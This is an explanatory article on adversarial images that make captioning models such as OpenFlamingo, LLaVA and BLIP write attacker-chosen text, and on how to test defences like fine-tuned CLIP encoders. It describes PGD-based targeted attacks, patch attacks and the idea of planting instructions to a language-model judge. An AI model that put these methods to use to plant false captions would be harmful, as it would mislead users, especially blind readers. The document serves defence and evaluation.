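# Defending image captioning models against adversarial images, and testing whether the defence works

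## How image captioning models work and how they are attacked

An image captioning model, or captioner, takes the pixel values of an image and returns a sentence that describes it, such as "A herd of horses grazing in a field." Captioners help people search collections of images, and they describe web pages to blind readers.

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered to make the model fail, usually through changes too small for a person to notice. The caption may become nonsense or a sentence the attacker chose in advance. Researchers have proposed several defences, but a recurring problem is that a defence can look strong against adversarial images computed for another model and be much weaker against those computed for the defended model itself. Understanding why requires knowing how a captioner produces its sentence and how an attacker exploits the same calculation.

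### From pixels to a sentence

Most current captioning models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, a connecting layer converts those vectors into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

OpenFlamingo, an open-source version of the Flamingo model, is a typical example. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) attacks a version with about 9 billion parameters that uses MPT-7B as its language model. Cross-attention layers between the language model's own layers connect the text to the image. Each cross-attention layer computes queries from the text so far and keys and values from the image, compares every query with every key, and mixes the values according to how well they match. The image therefore influences the choice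 of every token, so an attacker who can shift the image vectors can influence the whole caption.

The vision encoder in OpenFlamingo comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on about 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. Training makes the vectors of an image and its caption more similar and the vectors of mismatched pairs less similar. Captioners built on CLIP use only the image encoder. It is public and works well, so developers have built it into many captioners, often without changing its weights. A weakness in the encoder therefore tends to be a weakness in all of them.

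Given an image x, the captioner assigns a probability to any caption y made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the image and the tokens before it. Suppose the caption is "a brown dog" and the three factors are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5. The product is 0.06. In practice both training and attacks use the negative logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum:

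L(x, y) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

This is the loss, here 2.81. A low loss means that the model finds the caption likely for this image.

### The perturbation and the two objectives

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image. To keep it hard to see, most recent work caps the change to any single pixel value at ε, the perturbation budget. This ℓ∞ limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. It doesn't restrict how many values change, and normally nearly all of them do. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker chooses separately whether to raise or lower each one, so a tiny budget can have a large effect on the model's output.

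An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 is the smallest change the file can record, for example from 120 to 121. Schlarmann and Hein describe perturbations at 1/255 and 4/255 as hardly visible, especially at the smaller budget. At 8/255, a value can move by about 3% of the full range. Most viewers would miss that in a busy photograph, though someone looking closely at a clear sky or a plain wall may see a faint grain.

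In an untargeted attack the attacker wants the caption to be wrong in any way at all, and so looks for the perturbation that makes a true caption y as unlikely as possible:

maximize L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In a targeted attack the attacker has a text ŷ in mind and makes that text as likely as possible:

minimize L(x + δ, ŷ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An untargeted attack can raise the loss on a human caption without making the model's new caption false. In the "a brown dog" example, cutting the probability of "dog" from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the loss from 2.81 to 6.73, and the new caption is probably wrong. Cutting the probability of "brown" from 0.2 to 0.004 raises the loss by the same amount, but the model may then write "a dog on the grass", which is correct. An evaluation therefore has to score the caption that the model writes.

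The targeted objective is stricter. If the model always writes the most probable token, it outputs ŷ only if every token of ŷ is the most probable one at its position. Longer targets should therefore be harder to force, and the experiments on OpenFlamingo support this.

### Projected gradient descent on one pixel

An attacker who can compute gradients does not have to guess which way to move a pixel. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses this over and over. For an untargeted attack one step is:

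new image = clip( current image + α · sign(gradient of the loss) )

Here α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. Clipping, the projection in the name, moves any value outside the allowed range back to the edge of that range.

Take one pixel value of 120, a budget of 4/255 and a step of 3/255. The value may go anywhere from 116 to 124. Four steps might run as follows:

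| Step | Value before | Sign of gradient | After the move | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | + | 123 | 123 |
| 2 | 123 | + | 126 | 124 |
| 3 | 124 | − | 121 | 121 |
| 4 | 121 | + | 124 | 124 |

The sign flips at the third step because all the other values in the image have changed, so a brighter value here no longer helps. The attacker has to run the model and compute a new gradient at every step. A second clip keeps values between 0 and 255, so a pixel that starts at 254 can rise by only 1.

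For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss on ŷ and subtracts the step, so a positive gradient at the first step would lower the value from 120 to 117. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) give both forms of the update in their survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*. They count PGD among the most powerful attacks in the literature but note that it takes more computation than a one-step attack, which needs only a single gradient. Schlarmann and Hein used Auto-PGD (APGD), a variant that adjusts its step size as it runs.

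### What the attacker knows

PGD is a white-box attack, which means the attacker needs full access to the model's weights and gradients. Anyone who downloads an open model can mount one. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have this access. Some black-box attackers send images to the model and use its answers to improve the next attempt. Others run a transfer attack, in which they compute the adversarial image on another model whose weights they have and hope it also fools the target.

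Adversarial images computed on one model tend to work better on another the more alike the two models are. For image classifiers, Akhtar and colleagues roughly estimate from many papers that perturbations computed on Inception-v3 reduce accuracy by about 50% on the closely related Inception-v4 and by about 25% on the differently built ResNet-50. This also affects tests of a defence. A defence that changes the model's weights makes it less like the model on which the attacker computed the images, and that difference alone may weaken the attack.

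An attacker may also have partial knowledge of the model, which falls between the white-box and black-box settings. For instance, they may know the vision encoder but not the language model, which is realistic when the captioner is built on a public encoder.

An attacker with white-box access may have every weight of a captioner without knowing that a defensive filter cleans each image before it reaches the encoder. An attack that ignores the filter is a much weaker test of the defence than one that takes the filter into account.

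### Attacks on the older captioners

The first attacks targeted an earlier design that paired a convolutional neural network (CNN) as the encoder, usually one trained to classify images, with a recurrent neural network (RNN) as the language part. The RNN generates the caption word by word and keeps a running summary of the words so far.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, introduced Show-and-Fool, to their knowledge the first method for crafting adversarial examples for captioning models. They used it to attack Show-and-Tell, a CNN-RNN model. The method minimizes c · loss + ‖δ‖₂², where the second term penalizes the overall size of the perturbation, rather than capping the change to each pixel. A larger constant c makes the attack more likely to succeed but increases distortion, so the method searches for a small c that still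 works. At each position in the caption, the main loss compares the target word's score with the highest score of any other word, and it stops decreasing once the target word leads by a set margin.

They took the target captions from the model's own captions for other images, so each target was a sentence it could produce. On 1,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human captions, the model wrote the target word for word in 95.8% of cases. When they required only one to three chosen keywords anywhere in the caption, the attack succeeded in 96.0% to 97.5% of cases. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, later attacked three CNN-RNN captioners by forcing chosen words into chosen positions and letting the model fill in the rest.

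Chen and colleagues also tested their adversarial images on a second captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell. At the strongest setting, its captions came fairly close to the targets. The BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap in word sequences, was 0.245 between its captions and the targets, compared with 0.352 between the two models' captions for the same clean images. Chen and colleagues call such images highly transferable, but the perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 21.8, roughly ten times the 2.2 that was enough on the original model.

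In another experiment, they attacked only the CNN, aiming to change its class label, and succeeded on every image. When they fed those images to the captioner, only 22.4% of captions with one attack and 34.5% with another contained a word related to the false label, even though this was a much looser definition of success than before. The RNN takes the CNN's internal features as input, not the label, and an attack can change the label while leaving much of the information the RNN uses intact.

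*Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) trains a small network to produce a perturbation that makes the encoder's features for one image resemble those for another. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, the captioner then gave the first image exactly the caption of the second in 39.3% of cases at the smallest perturbation tested and 66.7% at the largest. These rates are lower than Show-and-Fool's, but the attacker needed only the encoder, not the language model. Keeping the language model secret may therefore do little to protect a captioner that uses a public CLIP encoder.

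*AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) introduces an attack that doesn't use gradients. The attack chooses a region of the image using a captioning network's attention map, which records how much each part of the image mattered for each word. An evolutionary search then tries out positions and colours for 500 to 1,000 pixels in that region and keeps changes that lower the caption's BLEU score. Each chosen pixel may change by up to 50 levels out of 255. An ℓ∞ limit instead allows small changes to every pixel, so the two kinds of budget can't be ranked by ε. Li and colleagues describe the attack as black-box. That description fits BLIP better than Show-Attend-and-Tell, their other target model, because they also give Show-Attend-and-Tell as an example of a network that supplies the attention map.

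### Defences for the older captioners

Few researchers seem to have worked on defending CNN-RNN captioners. Chen and colleagues suggested adversarial training (training on adversarial images) but did not try it. The captioning section of Akhtar and colleagues' 2021 survey covered only attacks, and the survey's examples of defences for tasks beyond ordinary classification were for tracking, open-set recognition and face recognition. Aafaq and colleagues tested whether a larger RNN resists attacks better and found that it does not. Caption quality collapsed in much the same way with 512 hidden units as with 2,048.

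Li and colleagues ran one of the few actual tests. They made up to 5,000 adversarial images with AICAttack, added them to the COCO training set, retrained Show-Attend-and-Tell, and ran a new attack on each retrained model. They report that the attack lowered BLEU-1 (overlap in single words) by 59.1 points for the ordinary model and 56.7 points for the model retrained with 5,000 images, which would be a very small gain.

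Even this gain is doubtful, because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The ordinary model's clean score is 71.8, so a loss of 59.1 would leave 12.7. But elsewhere the paper gives 12.7 as the loss, for the same model, dataset and attack. The BLEU-2 figures match in the same way, and the BLEU-4 figures nearly do. One of the tables seems to have swapped the score lost and the score left. If 59.1 is the score left after the attack, then retraining slightly lowered it, to 56.7.

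The experiment's design gave little reason to expect a better result. Li and colleagues generated the training images in advance, whereas stronger methods generate new ones as the model changes. They also retrained only the language part of the model, not the pretrained encoder, even though the perturbation first affects the encoder's features.

### OpenFlamingo under attack

Captioning models that use CLIP encoders and large language models are still vulnerable to adversarial images. Schlarmann and Hein attacked an undefended OpenFlamingo model in the white-box setting, using 500 steps of APGD on 1,000 images from each dataset. For the untargeted attack, they took one human caption per image as y and scored the results with CIDEr, which measures how well a caption's word sequences match human reference captions. A zero-shot model receives no example images beforehand, while a four-shot model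 receives four with captions. In the four-shot row below, the attacker changes only the image to be captioned.

| Test | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, zero-shot (CIDEr) | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| COCO, four-shot (CIDEr) | 94.6 | 11.3 | 2.1 |
| Flickr30k, zero-shot (CIDEr) | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| "Please reset your password", zero-shot (success) | – | 51.7% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", zero-shot (success) | – | 4.0% | 83.8% |

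As a baseline, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions at random among the COCO images and got an average CIDEr of 3.0. At 4/255 the attacked captions score below that, so by this measure they describe their images worse than human captions written for other photographs.

At 1/255, the smallest change an image file can record, the attack removes almost nine tenths of the zero-shot COCO score. The model captions an attacked picture of horses in a field as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. The example images in the four-shot prompt help only slightly. The attack also doesn't depend on changing every pixel. When Schlarmann and Hein kept only the largest 60% of the changes in each image and undid the rest, CIDEr at 1/255 recovered to no more than 25.0.

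In the targeted rows, an attack succeeds only if the output contains the whole target text. The short sentence appears for every image at 4/255 and for about half of them at 1/255. The longer sentence appears much less often at 1/255. That lower rate is weak evidence of safety, because Schlarmann and Hein only had the resources to run 500 steps in the full test and expected more steps to work better.

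### The honest user

Much of the concern about attacks on models that take images has focused on malicious users, who give a model a doctored picture to make it produce text that its developers tried to rule out. These users don't mind if the picture looks odd because it is their own, and some studies of these attacks have used perturbation budgets of 16/255 or more, or no limit at all.

Schlarmann and Hein instead consider an honest user who comes across an image that somebody else has tampered with. The attacker doesn't have to interfere with the user's device or the captioner, and only has to publish the image where people will find it. The image looks like an ordinary photograph to the user. The model has described such photographs reliably before, so the user has no particular reason to doubt it, and may follow a planted link or believe planted news.

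This is why the targeted attack worries them more than the untargeted one. One untargeted caption in their paper describes a picture of a banana drink as "A pug in an onion", which a sighted user would dismiss. A targeted caption such as "Please reset your password" reads like a message from the system. People who rely on captions because they cannot see the picture are at greater risk, since they may not question even a clumsy false caption. A program that turns captions into news copy without a human check is vulnerable in the same way.

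A defence matters most to such users at small perturbation budgets, because they or someone beside them might notice the noise at larger ones.

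## Stating what a defence must withstand and scoring the captions

A testable claim about a captioner's robustness describes an attacker and predicts a score. The statement "this captioner is robust" does neither, so no experiment could contradict it. The description of the attacker, called a threat model, gives the attacker's goal, the kind and size of change allowed, what the attacker knows, and how much computing the attacker uses.

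### A claim that an attack can refute

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) used adversarial images to fine-tune the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model. One of their experiments tests roughly this claim: the defended model never outputs any of six chosen texts, even when an attacker has all its weights, may change each pixel value by up to 4/255 and runs 10,000 steps of APGD per image.

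The attack could have refuted the claim, but two encoders fine-tuned at that budget withstood all 150 attempts (six texts on 25 images each), while every attempt on the original encoder succeeded. The abstract goes further, stating that targeted attacks too faint for a user to notice are "no longer possible" with the new encoder. The experiment doesn't support this stronger claim because, even setting sampling error aside, other texts or attackers with more computing time might still succeed.

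Changing the attacker's goal or the number of attack steps can reverse the conclusion about a model's robustness. Schlarmann and Hein tried different numbers of APGD steps on 100 COCO images at 1/255, with no defence in place. With ten steps, the attacks lowered CIDEr to 38.6 but never produced the target text. With 5,000 steps, CIDEr fell to 7.5 and the target text appeared for 83% of the images. A test using only ten-step targeted attacks would have made the undefended model look perfectly robust.

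Anyone claiming that a defence works also has to state which inputs the attacker controls. In the four-shot test at 1/255, "Please reset your password" appeared in 53.2% of outputs when Schlarmann and Hein perturbed only the image to be captioned, and in 86.0% when they also perturbed the four example images.

Robustness also depends on the prompt. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the image encoders of three models and found large losses in captioning performance. On ScienceQA, where the questions come with explanatory text, the models lost less than 7% of their accuracy under the same kind of attack at 8/255. A captioning prompt such as "Describe this image in a short sentence" includes no such text, so good results on question answering are weak evidence that a model's captions will withstand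 an attack.

The claim should state separately whether the attacker knows the model's weights, the defence and the defence's random draws. If a defence adds random noise to each image before encoding, for example, the claim should assume that the attacker knows the procedure, since people can read papers and code, but not the noise the system will draw next. The attacker can still average over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the system reuses one fixed noise pattern, the claim should assume that the attacker will learn it.

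### Patches and reusable patterns

A defence can pass a test against one kind of altered image and fail a test against another. A test under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 includes only images in which no pixel value changes by more than 4/255, so it leaves out images in which an attacker has repainted a small square. A test that allows only a few repainted squares leaves out images with a faint change to every pixel.

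*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks the captioning model BLIP by repainting square patches of an image. BLIP's encoder divides a 384 by 384 pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Parekh runs the model on a batch of Flickr photographs to find which patch positions most often receive the most attention. The attack may change only those positions. Over 150 steps, it adjusts one pattern, shared by the whole batch, to make a text such as "a picture of a balloon" more likely. The attacker can then paste the finished pattern onto a new photograph without further computation.

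In its strongest form, the pattern covers 7 of 577 patches, or about 1.2% of the image. (The image has only 576 patches; the extra one is presumably the summary token that such encoders add.) The method comes from Patch-Fool, an attack on image classifiers that lets each pixel in a chosen patch take any value from 0 to 255, so a viewer may well notice the squares.

Parekh tested each pattern on 50 COCO photographs that played no part in making it. The average success rates were:

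| Target words | 3 patches | 5 patches | 7 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive | 52% | 84% | 94% |
| Offensive | 61% | 89% | 96% |
| Offensive slang | 46% | 78% | 95% |

A sparse version spreads the changes over separate pixels across the image. It has to change far more pixels. "Balloon" succeeded on 76% of images with 20% of the pixels changed and on 98% with 27%.

These rates look higher than Schlarmann and Hein's for whole sentences, but the criterion for success seems easier. Parekh describes the targets as captions, yet the results are for single words, and one of the successful examples reads "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". The attack also needs full access to the model, and Parekh tried it only on BLIP, with no defence. How well a captioner with a fine-tuned encoder would withstand this attack is unknown and can't be inferred from its results under an ℓ∞ limit.

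A claim should separately mention attacks that reuse one perturbation on many images. An ℓ∞ claim with a limit of 4/255 covers any universal perturbation within that limit, as would a proof of the claim, but CaptionFool's pattern exceeds the limit. Running 10,000 steps for each of a million pictures takes a lot of computation. If a single pattern works on nearly all of them, the attacker computes it only once and doesn't need to see the pictures in advance.

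### How CIDEr scores a caption

For captions, the score that a claim predicts is usually CIDEr. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed it to measure how close a caption comes to what most people would write about an image. It compares n-grams, which are runs of one to four consecutive words, and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. The weight of an n-gram ω in a sentence s is

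g(ω, s) = (count of ω in s / count of all n-grams of that length in s) · log(N / N_ω)

where N is the number of images and N_ω is the number of images with ω in at least one reference caption. For each length n, these weights form a vector gₙ. The score is the cosine between the vectors of the caption c and a reference sⱼ, averaged over the m references and the four lengths:

CIDEr(c) = ¼ Σₙ (1/m) Σⱼ cos(gₙ(c), gₙ(sⱼ))

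Take a test set of 1,000 images, the reference "a dog on the sofa" and the false caption "a cat on the sofa". Suppose that "a", "on" and "the" occur in the references of every image, which gives them a weight of log 1 = 0. "Dog" and "cat" each occur for 100 images and "sofa" for 10. With base-10 logarithms, the weights are 1 for each animal and 2 for "sofa". (The base cancels out in the cosine, as does the sentence length.) In the order dog, cat, sofa, the reference is (1, 0, 2) and the caption is (0, 1, 2). Their dot product is 4 and each vector has length √5, so the cosine is 4/5. With similar invented weights for the longer n-grams, the calculation runs as follows:

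| n | Reference n-grams and weights | Also in the caption | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog 1, sofa 2 | sofa | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 2 | a dog 1, dog on 2, on the 1, the sofa 2 | on the, the sofa | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| 3 | a dog on 2, dog on the 2, on the sofa 2 | on the sofa | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| 4 | a dog on the 3, dog on the sofa 3 | none | 0 |

The average is 0.41. A caption identical to the reference would get 1.

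Published scores use a different scale. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) adopted a variant called CIDEr-D for the COCO evaluation server. It limits the credit for repeated words, lowers the score when the caption and reference differ in length (by 39% for a difference of six words), and multiplies the result by 10. Papers usually multiply this by another 100, so OpenFlamingo's clean score of 84.0 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.084.

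That is less bad than it sounds, because people also word their captions differently from one another. Chen, Fang and colleagues scored one extra human caption per image against five others and got 85.4 on the same scale. LLaVA with its original encoder scores 115.5 on COCO in Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues' tests. The higher score means that LLaVA's captions are closer to the typical COCO caption, not that it describes images better than a person does.

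### Correct captions that score low and wrong ones that don't

"A puppy lies across the couch" may describe the dog on the sofa well, but its CIDEr score is 0 because it shares only "a" and "the" with the reference, and both have zero weight. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives a real example from COCO. Two people described the same image as "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it", which have no words in common. Extra references help, because another writer may have chosen the same words as the caption being scored, but most evaluations have five per image.

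The false caption about the cat still gets 41% of the full score. With four more references that share nothing with it, the average drops to 0.082, or 82 on the published scale, which is close to the average score for a human caption. The correct caption, "a dog on the sofa", would get 200. Anderson and colleagues also warn about pairs of captions such as one about a young girl and one about a giraffe, both "standing on top of a" something. CIDEr's rarity weights should reduce this problem because the phrase is common, but they don't help when the correct part of the caption is the rare part, as with "sofa".

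CIDEr usually ranks a true caption above a false one. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that CIDEr gets 85.7% of pairs right on FOIL, a test in which a metric must score a correct caption higher than a copy with one wrong word. Guessing would get 50%. But a robust score is an average over many captions, and the wrong ones still add points to it.

CIDEr's agreement with human judgment depends on what people are judging. Anderson and colleagues compared scores with human ratings for 15 entries to a 2015 captioning contest and a set of human captions. CIDEr had a correlation of 0.43 with the share of captions that people considered at least as good as a human one, and 0.81 with ratings of correctness alone. *VELA* (2025) cites several later studies in which CIDEr and similar scores agree only weakly with people. Correctness matters more for a test of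 robustness, so the 0.81 is somewhat reassuring.

However, those ratings were for ordinary captioners making ordinary mistakes. An attack on an undefended model tends to produce captions with almost nothing right, which get very low CIDEr scores. A defended model under attack more often gets one thing wrong, such as calling a train a bus, which lowers the score only a little. CIDEr scores therefore probably make defended models look better than they are.

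### The floor

Schlarmann and Hein's CIDEr score of 3.0 for shuffled COCO captions is a better baseline for "no information about the image" than 0, although a score of 0 is possible. Their figure is the mean of 100 shuffles of 1,000 captions, with a standard deviation of 0.81, so a set of fluent captions unrelated to the images will mostly score between about 1.4 and 4.6.

Score differences near the floor therefore don't reflect differences in robustness. In Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues' tests on COCO under attack at 4/255, OpenFlamingo with the original encoder scores 1.1 and LLaVA scores 3.1, but LLaVA hasn't usefully kept more of the image. A model can also fall below the floor by writing badly. In one of Schlarmann and Hein's examples, a picture of giraffes made the model repeat "spider web". The floor of 3.0 applies to COCO, and an evaluation on Flickr30k or with a different number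 of images should use a floor computed by shuffling the captions in that evaluation.

### Did the attacker's text appear?

For a targeted attack, the simplest measure is whether the output contains the exact target text. The success rates for OpenFlamingo use this criterion, and Schlarmann and colleagues use it for LLaVA too. It is unambiguous and easy to check, but it treats a near miss the same as a caption the attack didn't change. For example, if the target is "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" and the model writes "surgery" instead of "vaccination", the attack counts as a failure.

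BLEU-4 gives partial credit. It is the geometric mean of four shares, each being the share of the output's n-grams of a given length, from one to four, that also occur in the target. In the "surgery" example the shares are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5. Their product is 1/2 and the fourth root is 0.84, or 84 out of 100. BLEU-4 lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the target. Schlarmann and Hein cut each output to the length of the target before scoring, because any text after the target would otherwise reduce the score.

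For the vaccination sentence at 1/255, the zero-shot success rate was only 4.0% but the BLEU-4 score was 10.0, so some outputs evidently contained pieces of the target. However, BLEU-4 can miss close matches in short texts. If the target is "Please reset your password" and the model writes "Please reset the password", no run of three words matches, so the sentence scores 0 even though a reader would understand it the same way. Chen, Fang and colleagues also note that BLEU works poorly on individual sentences.

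CIDEr doesn't work for this purpose because every image has the same target. Each n-gram in the target therefore occurs in every image's reference, so log(N / N_ω) = log 1 = 0 and all the weights are zero.

Neither containment nor BLEU-4 measures whether the user got a correct description. LLaVA with one of the fine-tuned encoders captions a photograph as a person in a red jacket skiing down a snowy hill. After the photograph is attacked with the target "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing", the model outputs "A man is standing in front of a computer screen." The target text is absent, so Schlarmann and colleagues count this as a success for the defence.

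This can happen because forcing every word of the target is harder than spoiling the true caption. An attack that moves the image vectors part of the way may fail to produce the target text but still remove the skier from the caption. Here the caption also seems to have moved towards the target's subject, though one example can't prove it. At 4/255, the same captioner never produced a target text, but an untargeted attack lowered its CIDEr from 102.4 on clean images to 40.9. An evaluation of targeted attacks should therefore also score the outputs against the true captions.

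### Scores that try to measure meaning

Anderson and colleagues proposed SPICE as an alternative to word matching. It reduces captions to objects, attributes and relations and compares those. "A dog on the sofa" becomes three items: dog, sofa, and dog-on-sofa. "A cat on the sofa" matches one of the three, so it scores 1/3. SPICE also accepts synonyms, so "couch" matches "sofa" and the puppy caption rises from 0 to 1/3. But "puppy" isn't listed as a synonym of "dog", so the true puppy caption scores the same as the false cat caption.

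Embedding scores compare vectors. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption, and it doesn't need reference captions. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (2025) reports the objection that CLIP learned from the alternative texts on web pages, which differ a lot from captions. PAC-S, a later variant of CLIPScore, fine-tunes CLIP on generated images and captions to reduce this problem.

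If a robustness test computes CLIPScore on the attacked image, the perturbation that distorted the captioner's CLIP encoding may distort the score in the same direction and make the false caption look like a good match. The evaluator should compute the score on the clean image, preferably with a different encoder.

Cui and colleagues scored captions without using the image. They turned each generated caption into a vector and searched the human captions of COCO's validation set, which has 40,504 images, for the nearest one. A generated caption counted as correct if the nearest human caption belonged to the same image. LLaVA's captions were correct for 36.6% of clean images and 13.1% after an attack on its encoder at 8/255. The clean figure is low, probably because many COCO photographs show similar scenes and a short, accurate caption fits several of them.

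A language model can also act as the judge. CLAIR prompts one to rate how well a caption agrees with the references. The judge doesn't receive the image, which *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* treats as a drawback, but here this also keeps the perturbation from reaching it. FLEUR uses a model that takes the image as input and needs no references, so it can give credit for true details that no reference mentions. It should likewise get the clean image. Judges of this kind would handle "puppy" and "couch" correctly, and *Rigel* (2026) adds that their judgments are often easier to interpret than a similarity between vectors.

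*CapProbe* (2026) reports that language-model judges tend to favour longer or more fluent text, and that their biases differ from judge to judge, which makes comparisons between captioners unreliable. The bias towards fluency matters under attack because false captions are often fluent. For example, an attacked OpenFlamingo model captioned a picture of an aeroplane taking off as "Abe Vigoda watching the Super Bowl". A defence that makes captions longer could also score higher without making them more accurate. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the text that the judge reads and could include instructions to the judge.

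*CapProbe* recommends limiting the language model to answering multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. The evaluator then checks the answers against a key. For example, "Which animal is on the sofa?" distinguishes a caption that mentions a dog from one that mentions a cat. The absolute score still depends on how well the model reads, so comparisons need to use the same model throughout. CIDEr is still needed for comparison with older results, but the question-based score can show whether a gain in CIDEr reflects more correct captions.

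### Clean and robust scores together

A captioner that ignores the image and always writes "a man standing in a room" is perfectly stable under attack. Its clean and robust scores are equal, but both are too low to be useful. It would still rank first in a paper that reported only the drop in score or the percentage of the clean score kept under attack.

Real defences show a milder form of this. Schlarmann and colleagues compare two methods of fine-tuning CLIP's encoder, TeCoA and FARE, at different training budgets. TeCoA trained at 4/255 gives LLaVA a clean CIDEr of 88.3 on COCO and 35.3 under attack at 4/255. FARE trained at 2/255 gives 109.9 and 31.0. TeCoA comes out ahead on the robust score and keeps 40% of its clean score against FARE's 28%. But its users lose 21.6 points on every ordinary image for a gain of 4.3 on attacked ones. If a share q of the images a user meets is adversarial,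 the average score is

(1 − q) · clean score + q · robust score

and TeCoA overtakes FARE only when q exceeds 83%. Few users face anything like that. The formula treats every lost point alike, however, and one planted message that sends a user to a fraudulent website can do more harm than many clumsy captions. Only someone who knows the application can weigh the two, and for that they need both numbers.

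The clean and attacked scores should also come from the same images. Schlarmann and colleagues scored clean captions on all available images but attacked ones on only 500, to save computing time. Using different sets adds sampling error, and it can also shift CIDEr itself if the evaluation code measures each phrase's rarity only among the images it scores.

### Refusals and false alarms

Some defences include a detector that withholds the caption when it finds signs of tampering. CIDEr does not define a score for a missing caption, and the choice of how to count one can change the result completely.

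Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacked images and mistakenly flags 5% of clean ones. The captions it lets through average 100 on clean images and 5 on attacked ones. If every refusal counts as 0, the clean score is 95 and the robust score is 0.5. If refused images are left out, the scores are 100 and 5. Leaving them out hides the false alarms and gives a high score to a detector that refuses every difficult image and accepts a few easy ones. Counting refusals as 0 is also misleading, because the robust score is then lower than that of a model with no detector, even though nine in ten attacked images no longer produce a false caption.

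A fair report scores a refusal on a clean image as 0, since the user asked for a description and got none. For attacked images, it gives the shares that end in a correct caption, a wrong caption and a refusal. How well a refusal works as a defence depends on the attacker's goal. It stops an attacker who wants to plant a message, but an attacker who only wants to keep a blind reader from learning what a picture shows still succeeds, although the reader at least knows that something is missing.

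Attacks are rare, so even a low false alarm rate can also produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, then out of 100,000 images this detector catches 90 of the 100 attacked ones and refuses 4,995 clean ones, which is about 55 false alarms for each attack it stops. Raising its threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. The evaluator should therefore fix the threshold on separate clean images before running the attack, and use it for both the clean and the robust results.

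## Vision encoders fine-tuned on adversarial images

Many defences for captioners built on CLIP change only the vision encoder's weights. The developer trains the public encoder a little longer on adversarial images and puts it back into the captioner. The network's architecture stays the same, so captioning takes no longer than before.

### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training searches for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

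minimize over θ: Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ), where each maximum is over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises the loss, and the developer looks for weights that make this maximum as small as possible. Computing the maximum exactly is infeasible for a network as large as CLIP's encoder, so developers approximate it with a few steps of PGD. For each batch of images, they run PGD against the current weights, update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and discard those images. A model trained on images made beforehand, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, can learn to handle those particular perturbations and remain vulnerable to new ones.

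PGD finds a harmful perturbation but not necessarily the most harmful one, so the loss recorded during training is only a lower bound on the maximum. A low loss can mean that the encoder is robust, or that a few steps of PGD were too weak to find a perturbation that breaks it. Determining which is the case requires testing the encoder with a stronger attack after training.

### Why a new encoder can protect the whole captioner

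In a captioner, the image affects the caption only through the vectors that the encoder passes to the language model. The caption for an image x is therefore g(φ(x)), where φ is the encoder and g is everything after it. If no perturbation within the budget changed φ(x), none could change the caption, whichever language model the developer had chosen. In practice, perturbations still change the vectors slightly, and g can amplify the change. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues the caption from the wrong word.

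Training the encoder alone also takes much less compute than training a language model with billions of parameters, and several captioners can share the result. Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into both OpenFlamingo and LLaVA without retraining either. This only works if the new encoder gives clean images nearly the same vectors as the old one, because the connecting layer and the language model were trained on the old encoder's vectors. To resist attacks, the new encoder also has to keep the vectors of perturbed images close to those of the clean images.

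### TeCoA and its class names

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2023 to make CLIP a more robust image classifier. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of texts such as "A photo of" followed by a class name. The score for class k is the cosine between the two vectors:

f_k(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k))

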